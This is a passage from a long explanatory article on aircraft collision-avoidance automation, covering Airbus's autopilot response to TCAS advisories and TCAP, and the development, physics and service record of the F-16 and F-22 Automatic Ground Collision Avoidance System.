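A real autopilot starts to pull up at once but increases the pull gradually. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from the European air traffic research program, gives an example in which the pull grows by 0.03 g every second. At that rate, the Airbus is climbing at about 725 feet per minute after five seconds and reaches its target of 1,700 feet per minute after just under eight seconds.

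The standard pilot in the TCAS calculations waits five seconds, then pulls up at 0.25 g to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds late and weakly might wait ten seconds and climb at only 1,000 feet per minute. If the pull ends as soon as the aircraft reaches its target climb rate, the heights gained are roughly as follows.

| Seconds after the RA | Autopilot | Standard pilot | Late, weak pilot |
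|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 feet | 0 feet | 0 feet |
| 10 | 140 feet | 90 feet | 0 feet |
| 15 | 280 feet | 210 feet | 70 feet |
| 20 | 420 feet | 340 feet | 150 feet |

After 20 seconds, the autopilot is only about 80 feet above the pilot who responds to the standard, and half of that difference comes from the autopilot's higher target speed. It is 270 feet above the pilot who responds late and weakly, so most of the mode's benefit comes from replacing poor responses.

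If the aircraft has climbed 600 feet by "Clear of conflict", returning to 35,000 feet at 1,000 feet per minute takes 36 seconds.

### Airline demonstrations and SESAR's simulations

Airbus demonstrated the mode to seven airlines: Air France, British Airways, KLM, Lufthansa, Northwest, SAS and United. According to HindSight, all of them considered it a fundamental safety improvement. This is Airbus's own account of its demonstration, so it is better evidence that pilots found the mode easy to use than that the mode prevents collisions. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, certified the mode on the A380 in August 2009.

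SESAR then studied whether automatic responses would also work on other manufacturers' aircraft. Airbus and the French air navigation service took part. They simulated autopilots with delays of three, four, five and seven seconds and accelerations from 0.15 to 0.30 g, and compared each with traffic in which no aircraft had the mode.

In some scenarios, only half the aircraft had the mode, and in others, 20 percent of crews switched it off and ignored the RA. Crews without the mode flew their RAs by hand, either like the standard pilot or with the range of responses seen in real operations. SESAR based its requirements on the comparison with the standard pilot because that was the harder test for the autopilot.

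Three combinations reduced the collision rate and increased the vertical gap in every scenario:

- a delay of three seconds and at least 0.15 g
- a delay of four seconds and at least 0.20 g
- a delay of five seconds and at least 0.30 g

They also reduced the number of RAs that TCAS had to strengthen or reverse. An autopilot meets the requirement if it gains at least as much height as one of these combinations would, even if its pull builds up differently.

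In simulations, one autopilot exactly copied the standard pilot's first response, waiting five seconds and then maneuvering at 0.25 g. It improved every measure when all crews followed their resolution advisories, but made some slightly worse when a fifth of crews didn't. The main reason was that it responded just as slowly to later commands, although TCAS is designed for a faster and stronger reaction to those.

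SESAR's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, a summary of the 2011 exercise in Toulouse, reports that the automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds. The standard pilot's delay is five seconds. The four-second figure is probably the delay of an equivalent simulated response, because a real autopilot starts maneuvering immediately.

The results come from simulations with TCAS version 7.1, and the requirements cite a separate validation report for the details. The results are stronger evidence of reduced risk than of any particular number of prevented collisions.

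SESAR probably made the benefit look too small by assuming in its simulations that crews would disobey as many RAs with the mode as without it. Under the older procedure, a pilot who does nothing disobeys the RA, but with the mode, an engaged autopilot follows the RA unless the pilot intervenes.

Airbus later found some evidence of this in service. Safety First reported that crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of RAs in an analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. The article does not give the number of RAs, but at the rate for short- and medium-haul flights, about one per 3,000 flights, there would have been only about 43. The 91 percent figure also measures crews' trust in the mode rather than how well the aircraft responded. Some crews in the other 9 percent may have followed the RA correctly by hand.

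### Preventing needless RAs

An autopilot that flies every RA also flies the unnecessary ones, many of which occur when aircraft are about to level off 1,000 feet apart. Airbus, the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) advise pilots to slow their climb or descent as they approach their assigned altitude, usually to 1,500 feet per minute or less. Pilots rarely do so, according to *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* (Botargues, 2012).

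After a pilot responded wrongly to one of these RAs in March 2003, French accident investigators suggested that manufacturers consider TCAS thresholds when designing how autopilots level off. Airbus developed TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP) in response to that suggestion and to requests from airlines.

If a TA occurs while the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, TCAP makes the autopilot begin to level off early, using 0.15 g instead of the usual 0.05 g to reduce vertical speed quickly. The aircraft then covers the last 2,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute or less. This doesn't conflict with the rule against maneuvering on a TA, because TCAP only slows a climb or descent to an altitude the crew has already selected.

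Botargues gives the example of an A320 climbing to 13,000 feet at 2,800 feet per minute while an A340 descends to 14,000 feet at 2,200 feet per minute. TCAS issues traffic advisories when the aircraft are at 11,600 and 15,300 feet. About 15 seconds later, they are roughly 2,400 feet apart vertically and closing at 5,000 feet per minute. At that rate they would reach the same altitude in 29 seconds, so TCAS issues a resolution advisory to each.

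Now suppose the A320 has TCAP and reduces its vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute after its TA. By the time the RAs would have come, the gap is about 2,700 feet and closing at 3,700 feet per minute, so the aircraft are 44 seconds from the same altitude instead of 29. Neither crew gets an RA, even though only one aircraft has TCAP.

In a SESAR assessment using a large model of European encounters, TCAP prevented more than 95 percent of RAs in these 1,000-foot level-offs. Such level-offs accounted for more than 55 percent of all RAs, so TCAP could halve the total for an aircraft that has it. An affected level-off takes only 40 seconds longer on average.

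TCAP and the AP/FD TCAS mode work well together. TCAP removes many of the RAs that do not need a maneuver, so a larger share of the RAs the autopilot flies are genuine. Neither function helps with false RAs.

### Which airliners have the mode

Every A350 and A380 has the AP/FD TCAS mode, but it is not available for the A340. Airbus has installed it by default on A330s since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017. Older aircraft have been slower to get it. As of September 2021, only 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of A320-family aircraft had it enabled, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

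New deliveries have probably raised these shares since then. Airlines could have raised them sooner, because some older aircraft already had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated. Crews that had the mode mostly used it, so the main delay came from airlines' decisions about aircraft they already owned.

Other manufacturers can follow existing standards. RTCA, a US standards organization, published guidance on coupling autopilots to TCAS in December 2010, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has written a specification for such systems.

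### The pilots' conditions

Pilots' organizations had strongly opposed Soft Walls and an airliner recovery system with no off switch. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) instead responded to automatic resolution advisories (RAs) with a list of conditions in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014). The Airbus mode meets most of those conditions.

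| IFALPA's condition | Does the Airbus mode meet it? |
|---|---|
| Works through the flight director, with the autopilot or by hand | Yes |
| Flies all RAs with moderate forces and deviations, but does not act below 1,500 feet | Partly: it can act lower |
| Lets the pilot disengage the autopilot before or during the maneuver | Yes |
| Warns the pilot before changing the path | Yes, if a TA comes first |
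| Can return the aircraft to its cleared path | Yes |
| Shows clearly that the maneuver will avoid the other aircraft | Partly: it shows the vertical speed to fly |
| Gives the most urgent warning priority | Yes |

IFALPA wanted the 1,500-foot limit to avoid nuisance activations during takeoff and landing. The Airbus mode follows the lower limits built into TCAS, under which an RA continues until a descending aircraft passes below 900 feet above the ground. The mode can therefore act between about 900 and 1,500 feet during a descent, where IFALPA would not want it to. Airbus partly addressed this with a procedure planned for May 2022, which requires crews to abandon the landing if they hear any "Climb" command on final approach.

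The condition on displays is harder to judge. A needle in the green zone shows the crew that the aircraft is obeying the RA, but not how far apart the two aircraft will pass. Pilots flying by hand have no better information, so crews using the mode are no worse off.

The pilot can disengage the autopilot in this mode, but SESAR went further than IFALPA by forbidding any means of disabling the mode in advance while TCAS continues to issue RAs. A crew that doesn't intend to follow RAs has to switch TCAS to TAs only. IFALPA is concerned with the pilot's authority over one aircraft, while SESAR's rule also protects the people in the other aircraft, because disobeying a coordinated RA makes both less safe.

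### Monitoring, mixed fleets and manual skill

Pilots now have to monitor the autopilot, and they can make mistakes at that too. An aircraft near its performance limits may be unable to climb as fast as TCAS commands. A pilot who sees the vertical speed needle stay in the red zone might conclude that the autopilot has failed, take over and maneuver in the wrong direction. SESAR found that even a weak climb is better than abandoning the maneuver, and it required special training for any display that shows crews the aircraft cannot reach the commanded climb rate.

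Mode confusion is another risk. To limit it, the requirements prohibit labeling the mode on the display as ordinary vertical speed control, and they require an alert to the crew if the mode disengages during an RA. Confusion is also possible after "Clear of conflict", when the autopilot heads for the selected altitude. The controller may want the aircraft somewhere else, so the crew has to notice the mode change and correct it.

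The same problem is more dangerous in mixed fleets, where a pilot might fly an A320 with the mode one day and an identical-looking A320 without it the next. Leaving the autopilot on is the correct response to an RA in the first aircraft, but it would leave the second on a collision course.

Airbus responds that the crew can look up the aircraft's equipment before the flight, and that the blue "TCAS" at the TA confirms that the mode is ready. The check is simple, but the crew may have only about 13 seconds for it in a high-altitude encounter. Safety First argues that airlines should still activate the mode on the aircraft that can use it. This is reasonable, because keeping the whole fleet on the older procedure would preserve the poor responses the mode was designed to correct. The danger will shrink as airlines retire or upgrade their older aircraft.

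Crews must therefore practice both procedures, and the training programs that Airbus cites recommend TCAS practice at least once every three years. Pilots who usually let the autopilot respond may get worse at flying an RA by hand. They have little skill to lose, though, because real RAs are rare and crews already fly most "Climb" and "Descend" commands incorrectly. The flight director also makes the manual maneuver easier when the mode is available. The pilot most at risk is one who relies on the mode and gets an RA when it is out of service.

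## How automatic ground collision avoidance was built for fighters, 1984 to 2014

Fighter pilots routinely attack in steep dives and fly through valleys at 200 feet or lower, which airliner crews almost never have a reason to do. A recovery system for a fighter therefore has to allow nearly every dive and intervene only when the pilot hasn't noticed an impending collision with the ground.

In about the first thirty years of F-16 service, the U.S. Air Force counted 87 aircraft and 69 lives lost to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Engineers tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, a program manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings could not help pilots who had passed out, and often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

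### A safety device for a research aircraft

The automatic system began as protection for test pilots. In the mid-1980s, the Air Force and NASA were testing automated attack maneuvers on a modified fighter, the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration F-16 (AFTI/F-16). Engineers added an automatic recovery so that pilots could fly those tests safely, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012).

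This version measured height with a radar altimeter, so, like the original ground proximity warning system, it could not detect a mountain ahead. But it already had a good method for timing the recovery, which Bice, Howard and Skoog (1990) describe in the patent *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*. A computer uses the aircraft's current state of flight to calculate how much height a recovery would lose, and starts the pull-up at that height.

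By 1992, the engineers had replaced the radar altimeter with a digital terrain map. Using the map and the aircraft's satellite position, the computer could find the ground several miles away in any direction. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, ordinary F-16s could not yet use this method, partly because data storage was too limited. Mark Skoog, one of the patent's inventors, later compressed terrain data that NASA had gathered from space to fit in an aircraft's memory.

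In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) used documents and interviews with the program's engineers to trace its history from its start in 1984. They found that until 1997 the Air Force treated the system as test equipment and never as a main subject of research. The system had already saved a test pilot in 1995, according to a profile of Skoog by Service to America Medals, an awards program for US public servants.

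In 1996 the Air Force money ran out, and the team looked for a partner abroad. Sweden had reason to join because its air force routinely flew 100 feet above mountainous terrain and had about twice the American rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account on F-16.net by a reporter who flew in the test aircraft. The two countries paid for flight tests in 1997 and 1998 that produced most of the eventual design.

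### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: it must not cause an accident, must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. If two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one applies, even if that means the system stays inactive while the aircraft crashes.

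Under the "do no harm" requirement, Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. Engineers must also plan for bad data to meet this requirement. The software that moves the controls runs on redundant flight control computers, which Griffin and colleagues say must meet the standard for equipment that can crash an aircraft. The map and the path predictions can run on ordinary, non-redundant computers, because monitoring software in the flight controls checks their health and blocks a recovery if something is wrong. The 1998 version also went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, because it would otherwise have treated every landing as a collision.

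The "do not interfere" requirement determines when the system acts. Pilots must be able to fly at low level, attack ground targets, practice dogfights and hold close formation without an unwanted pull-up, so the system has to wait until the last moment, when only a hard maneuver can avoid the ground.

To "prevent collisions," the system needs the map, the prediction and the automatic pull-up, but it can use them only within the other two limits. The designers accepted that some aircraft would still crash. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) predicted that the system would eliminate 90 percent of the F-16's CFIT accidents, and other Air Force estimates put the figure at 98 percent.

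Ranking collision prevention last meant giving up a few recoveries to keep the system switched on, which was probably the choice that would save the most pilots. Pilots had a history of switching such systems off, and a system that is off saves nobody. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of existing equipment. In the cost test described earlier, C is also high for a fighter, since an unneeded pull-up can ruin an attack or lift the aircraft into an enemy's view.

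### From terrain map to pull-up

The computer first gets the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. It then locates the aircraft on a terrain map that the pilot loaded before takeoff.

The computer then scans part of the map. In straight flight, it scans a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. In a turn, the fan extends into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The computer divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a two-dimensional profile of the ground, like the outline of a mountain range seen from the side.

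This saves a great deal of computing, but the computer treats a peak at the edge of the fan as though it were straight ahead. If the fan is too wide, hills on either side will trigger needless pull-ups when a pilot flies down a valley. If the fan is too narrow, the aircraft may drift into a hill that the computer left out.

Meanwhile, the computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust. The 1998 software also tracked the fuel burned and the weight and drag of the weapons.

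Finally, the computer compares the predicted recovery path with the ground profile, allowing a margin for errors in the position, the map and the prediction. As long as the path clears the profile, the pilot still has time to act and the system does nothing. When any point on the path touches the profile, the system starts the recovery. Auto GCAS tests this recovery path, whereas an ordinary warning system extends the aircraft's current path to see whether it meets the ground. A steep dive therefore triggers Auto GCAS only when the aircraft has almost run out of room to recover.

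If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the 1998 autopilot first pushed at negative 1 g to raise the nose toward the sky, then rolled upright at 180 degrees per second. As the wings passed the vertical, it began to pull, adding about 4 g every second until it reached 5 g. If the aircraft was too slow to sustain 5 g, the autopilot used the highest angle of attack allowed, and a voice called "Power! Power!" to tell the pilot to open the throttle.

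The autopilot returned control to the pilot within seconds, once the flight path pointed above the terrain, and the voice announced, "You got it!"

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) classifies Auto GCAS as run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the main controller and a simple backup takes over at a safety limit. Because the main controller here is the pilot, the engineers only needed to make sure that the backup could still save the aircraft when it took over, and did not need to predict what a pilot might do wrong.

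### Chevrons and the pilot's controls

About five seconds before a recovery, two chevrons appeared at the sides of the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. They moved toward each other as time ran out. When their points touched, they formed a flashing cross, a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!" and the autopilot took over. The version that entered service also uses converging chevrons and a sound.

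The chevrons show how much time is left, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose can let them move toward each other, then pull up before they meet. They can still distract the pilot, and on one low-level run in 1998 the test pilot removed them from the display.

Fighter pilots, like airline pilots before them, insisted on final authority, so the test team began with a system that the pilot could always override by moving the stick. Flight tests showed that pushing the stick the wrong way for only 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude, enough to turn a recovery into a crash. The team therefore revised the design so that the pilot could not roll or yaw the aircraft during the maneuver but could pull harder, or cancel the recovery with a switch or a firm push on the stick.

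The compromise removed accidental interference but still allowed a deliberate veto. Niedober and colleagues later asked 15 of the program's engineers for the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto GCAS. Four-fifths picked level 7 on Sheridan's scale, at which the computer acts and then always informs the human.

### How much height a recovery costs

A simple formula shows why a few seconds matter so much. Suppose a fighter is diving at angle a below the horizon, with its wings level and its speed V constant. It pulls up at load factor n, the number of g the pilot feels. Gravity bends the flight path down while the wings bend it up, so the dive angle shrinks at a rate of g(n − cos a)/V. The aircraft sinks at V sin a throughout. Dividing the sink rate by the rate at which the angle shrinks, and adding up the result until the aircraft is level, gives

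height lost = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos a)/(n − 1))

For an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 meters per second (about 490 knots) that pulls up at 5 g, V²/g is about 6,370 meters and the logarithm is 0.033. The aircraft therefore loses about 210 meters of altitude during the pull, which takes a little over three seconds.

Before the pull begins, the aircraft is sinking at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 meters per second. A pilot who takes two seconds to react loses 250 meters, more than the aircraft loses during the entire pull. How the two losses compare depends on the dive angle.

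| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull | Height lost in a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 87 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 250 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 430 m |
| 90° | 1,420 m | 500 m |

Removing the human delay makes the largest relative difference in shallow dives, where the pull-up loses almost no altitude. In steep dives, the strength of the pull matters more.

The formula also helps explain why the designers chose about 5 g. In the 30-degree dive, a 2 g pull would lose 800 meters, so the system would have to interrupt the pilot far earlier. A 9 g pull would lose about 105 meters, but this would let the system wait less than a second longer than at 5 g, and the pull would be much harder on a pilot who may just have passed out.

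Aircraft lose more height than this in real recoveries. The formula assumes that the aircraft reaches 5 g instantly, but building up to it at 4 g per second loses about as much height as a half-second delay, which is 60 meters in the 30-degree dive. Rolling upright from a bank of 135 degrees takes another three-quarters of a second, in which the aircraft loses up to 95 meters. The formula also leaves out rising ground, errors in the map and position, and changes in speed during the maneuver.

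The table also shows that a fixed recovery altitude set high enough for a vertical dive would interrupt a pilot in a shallow dive more than a kilometer too soon. The F-22 program nevertheless chose a preset altitude and dropped the terrain scanning, according to Air Force Magazine. This is much simpler, but it gives up some protection, some freedom to fly low, or both.

### How late is late enough?

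Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. In 1997, the American and Swedish team measured time instead. Test pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the engineers could identify runs where a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

Niedober and colleagues report that a recovery had to be aggressive and timely for pilots to accept it. An aggressive recovery used much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver, and a timely one started neither too early to be useful nor too late to work. A single equation could approximate the earliest acceptable start as 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would just clear the ground.

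Skoog calls the time left before that last moment the available reaction time. It is shorter than the time to impact, although Air Force Magazine describes the pilots' limit as about 1.5 seconds from impact. In the 30-degree dive above, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is 188 meters up and can no longer recover, because the pull takes 210 meters. A pilot with 1.5 seconds of available reaction time is at about 400 meters, just over three seconds from impact.

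A warning system will therefore always annoy some pilots. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, and a warning that allows those two seconds must sound at least half a second before pilots consider a recovery necessary. Auto GCAS can wait longer. Burns said the team designed it to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available, which in the example means starting the pull at 240 to 310 meters.

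The 1.5 seconds also limited how inaccurate the equipment could be. If the aircraft's position or the ground's height is uncertain, the system has to start its maneuver early to be safe, and all these allowances together must fit within the 1.5 seconds. In the 10-degree dive, the aircraft descends only about 65 meters in that time. A poor map would therefore have made the system a nuisance even if it detected every mountain, which is one reason good terrain data mattered.

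This limit may not hold for squadron pilots, because it was set by test pilots on planned runs, who knew the ground was coming and were watching it. A squadron pilot busy with an attack might tolerate a later or an earlier recovery. But the engineers aimed for less than 0.8 seconds when the test pilots had accepted 1.5, so they had some room for such differences.

### Turning the pilots' rule into mathematics

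Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, use a formal definition of a timely and aggressive recovery that they take from earlier research. It has two conditions:

- The smallest gap between the aircraft and the terrain during the recovery exactly equals a chosen buffer height.
- At least one control command stays at its maximum or minimum allowed value from the start of the recovery until the closest point to the ground.

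A pull-up does not meet the definition if it starts so early that it leaves too large a gap, or if it is so gentle that the controls never reach their limit.

The two researchers then designed a controller that aims to meet these conditions without predicting a whole recovery path. It enforces a rule at every moment:

vertical acceleration + k₂ × climb rate + k₁ × height above the buffer ≥ 0

In a dive, the climb rate is negative. High above the buffer, the height term outweighs it, so the rule does not restrict the pilot. As the aircraft descends, the height term shrinks until only an upward acceleration can keep the sum from going negative. The computer then selects the pitch rate closest to the pilot's command that satisfies the rule, while rolling the wings level. Larger values of k₁ and k₂ make the computer intervene later and pull up harder. Altunkaya and Özkol calculated suitable values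 in advance for many combinations of bank, pitch and speed, and added a separate layer to keep the aircraft within its g and angle-of-attack limits.

They tested the design on a simulated F-16 in 850 random dives, with pitch angles from 10 to 75 degrees below the horizon, speeds from 200 to 350 meters per second and a buffer of 100 meters. The aircraft avoided the ground in 849 of them, or 99.88 percent. Its lowest point averaged 100 meters, equal to the buffer. The one failed dive began at 1,121 meters, with the aircraft banked 97 degrees and pitched 65 degrees down at 330 meters per second. The controller pulled 9 g, but the aircraft still hit the ground. By the formula above, a 9 g pull from such a dive loses about 770 meters of altitude even if the wings are already level. In real flight, a working system would normally have acted before the aircraft reached that position.

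The simulation is good evidence that the method can pull up late and hard, but much weaker evidence that pilots would not find it a nuisance. No pilot judged the recoveries, and the ground in the 850 dives was flat, so no hills beside the flight path could cause a needless pull-up. When the researchers simulated a pilot who kept pushing toward the ground, the controller protected the aircraft, but its pitch commands switched rapidly back and forth.

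The definition can also conflict with the results of the 1997 tests. In a 10-degree dive at 250 meters per second, a 100-meter buffer makes the recovery start about 2.3 seconds before the last possible moment. That is timely under the formula, but the test pilots would have found it too early. A pilot cruising at 200 feet would already be below the buffer. For low-level flying, the buffer has to be much smaller or vary with the dive.

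### Diving at GCAS Mountain

In the 1998 tests, the team flew more than 350 maneuvers on 29 flights over the California desert. They re-enacted fatal accidents and flew straight at the slopes of a peak they nicknamed GCAS Mountain. For safety, they usually gave the computer ground elevations that were higher than the real ones.

In one run, the pilot imitated a G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) by relaxing the controls in a hard turn. The nose dropped until the aircraft was diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots. The system pulled it out 280 feet above an imaginary floor set 6,000 feet up.

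For the mission test, the pilot set the floor at 50 feet and flew a low-level course at about 200 feet and more than 520 knots, flying over power lines and rolling upside down to pull down behind ridges. The system never intervened. This was encouraging, but it was a single demonstration on a planned course by a pilot who knew the system well.

According to Skoog's briefing for the next round, the crews first flew every run in a simulator. In the air, they began with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Engineers on the ground watched the altitude, speed, dive and bank, and called an abort if any went out of bounds. The pilot could also start the automatic recovery early by squeezing the gun trigger.

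These tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Shapiro gives the exact number of recoveries as 1,670 and says there were no failures.

With that many successes, a failure rate much above 0.2 percent is unlikely, at least in the conditions the team tested. The evidence on nuisance activations is weaker. If the system needlessly interrupted a pilot once in several thousand hours, the team would probably not have seen it happen in 141 hours. The Air Force kept adjusting the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers after 2010, partly to reduce nuisance activations, according to its *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

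### The missing flight hours

After the 1998 flights, the reporter judged the system about 95 percent ready, but there was no funded program to finish it. Griffin and colleagues explain that F-16s in service would have needed new avionics and flight control hardware, which was too expensive. The Air Force upgraded much of this equipment between 2000 and 2005, which removed the largest technical obstacle.

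Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, made the case for spending the money. In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to cut accidents by half. Mapes reviewed the ground collision program that year and found that the earlier study the Air Force had relied on when it halted the work counted accidents but not hours flown, so nobody could use it to compare accident rates.

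Mapes obtained the flying hours and checked the accident reports. He concluded that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical faults. In his business case of 2005 and 2006, he found that the new warning systems had not changed the rate of CFIT, and that fighters could reach the Pentagon's target only with Auto GCAS.

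He estimated that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft, while Skoog's briefing gave a return of 23 to 1. A Pentagon safety council put in $2.5 million to start the program that ran the final research flights.

Pilots' resistance shaped the design more than it delayed it. It led to the late activation, the ranking of the requirements and the switch that lets a pilot cancel a recovery, and the team had settled most of these by 1998. Limited storage and computing power caused much of the delay before then. The next 16 years were spent mainly on waiting for affordable hardware, persuading the Pentagon to pay, and testing and integrating the finished system.

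Even in 2014, the solution covered only newer F-16s with digital flight controls. About 1,400 older F-16s worldwide had analog flight control computers, which had no software to change. Griffin and colleagues describe adding a digital processor to the spare slot in each of the analog computer's four redundant sections. The processors add recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before the signals reach the original circuits, which don't need to change. By 2012, the team had modified two computers, and one had passed its first environmental tests.

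Test pilots began flying the production version for the newer aircraft in the fall of 2011, and operational testing finished in the summer of 2014. The Air Force started installing it in September 2014, and it prevented its first crash in squadron service that November.

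## The service record in fighters, 2014 to 2026

Auto GCAS first saved a pilot in squadron service in November 2014. He was conscious and diving steeply in an F-16 to fire on a ground target when the system began to pull up. He pulled too, reaching 7 g, and Air Force Magazine reported that he recovered about 1,300 feet higher than he would have with the automatic 5 g pull alone. Less than two months later, the system saved a second F-16 pilot over the Mediterranean. By April 2022, the Air Force credited it with saving 15 fighters.

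### An unconscious trainee over Arizona

The best-documented save happened on May 5, 2016. A trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practicing combat maneuvers with the Arizona Air National Guard, and his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying a second F-16. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit quotes Ocho, who remembered starting a turn and watching O'Sullivan's jet, then waking up to the word "recover." His vision usually narrowed gradually under high g, but that day he had no such warning.

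The turn reached 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes a timed account of the dive, and Airman Magazine's *Point of Recovery* gives the lowest altitude.

| Approximate time | Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 17,000 feet | not given | Ocho loses consciousness with the afterburner on |
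| 22 seconds | 12,320 feet | 587 knots | Nose almost 50 degrees down; first call of "recover" |
| 24 seconds | 10,800 feet | 613 knots | Nose 55 degrees down; second call |
| 26 seconds | 8,760 feet | 652 knots | Third call; Auto GCAS acts |
| Just under 30 seconds | under 4,400 feet | not given | Recovery from the lowest point |

When Auto GCAS acted, the jet was losing about 900 feet per second. Ocho said he was confused for one second after waking. By the time he began to pull up, the system had started the recovery.

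The formula for the height lost in a pull-up gives about 3,800 feet for a 5 g pull from this dive. The jet loses roughly another 450 feet while building up to 5 g, so the total is close to what it actually lost. Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so it could not take the engine out of afterburner. The speed gained between the first call and the recovery alone increased the height needed for the pull by nearly a quarter.

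Ocho probably would not have saved himself. A pilot with G-LOC is incapacitated for an average of 12 seconds and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). After those 27 seconds, an average pilot in this dive would have started the pull about a second later than Auto GCAS did, which would have been too late.

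### The other documented saves

The Air Force Safety Center gave Popular Science details of several later events, which it published in two articles, *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* and *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Together with the earlier accounts, these articles cover five F-16 saves and three F-22 saves.

| Date | Aircraft and place | Cause | Height when the system acted | Source |
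|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | F-16, strafing dive | Not given | Not given | Air Force Magazine |
| Around the end of 2014 | F-16, Mediterranean | Not given | Not given | Air Force Magazine |
| May 5, 2016 | F-16, Arizona | G-LOC | 8,760 feet above sea level | Jaros |
| December 6, 2016 | F-22, Gulf of Mexico | Disorientation | Warning only, at 1,540 feet above sea level | Popular Science |
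| January 23, 2020 | F-16, Nevada | G-LOC | 2,600 feet above ground | Popular Science |
| June 2020 | F-22, Alaska | Disorientation | 13,520 feet above sea level | Popular Science |
| July 16, 2020 | F-16, Nevada | G-LOC | 4,000 feet above ground | Popular Science |
| March 2, 2021 | F-22, Pacific | Distraction | 4,520 feet above water | Popular Science |

G-LOC is the most common cause in the table, but The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that disorientation was the most common across all the saves. In cloud or darkness, a pilot stops feeling a steady bank because the inner ear gets used to it. The pilot over Alaska was concentrating on a display while the jet rolled to 135 degrees, three-quarters of the way to upside down, and its nose kept dropping.

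The pilot over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft during a practice dogfight. While searching for it, the pilot flew into a 42-degree dive at about 800 miles per hour.

### Dating the totals

The system had saved four pilots by August 2016. By late 2017 it had saved seven pilots and six F-16s, according to an article reposted by Grams luftfartsblogg (2017), a Norwegian aviation blog. One of those F-16s was a two-seater, so later totals have one more pilot than aircraft. In the spring of 2020, a Lockheed Martin post quoted by Defence Blog put the totals at ten pilots and nine F-16s, and the July save in Nevada raised them to 11 and ten.

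Two undated web pages give higher numbers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. This count probably dates from around 2022, when Lockheed Martin recognized 11 pilots saved in F-16s and one in an F-22. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Parts of that page were evidently written in early 2019, since it describes the F-35 installation as planned for that June, but the count must be later than the company's 2022 figure.

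The most recent official total with a date is the Air Force's April 2022 count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist still cited it in November 2025.

### Would the aircraft have crashed?

O'Sullivan didn't know whether his student or the system had pulled out of the Arizona dive until he saw the head-up display recording after the flight. People therefore judge later whether the system saved the aircraft, using recordings, flight data and interviews.

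Organizations don't always agree on which events count as saves. The Air Force Safety Center and the F-22 program office counted all three F-22 events. A safety office in the Department of Defense examined the same events and accepted only the one over Alaska. Lockheed Martin normally analyzes each F-16 activation itself, but it lacked the data to do so for the F-22 and adopted the Defense Department office's conclusion.

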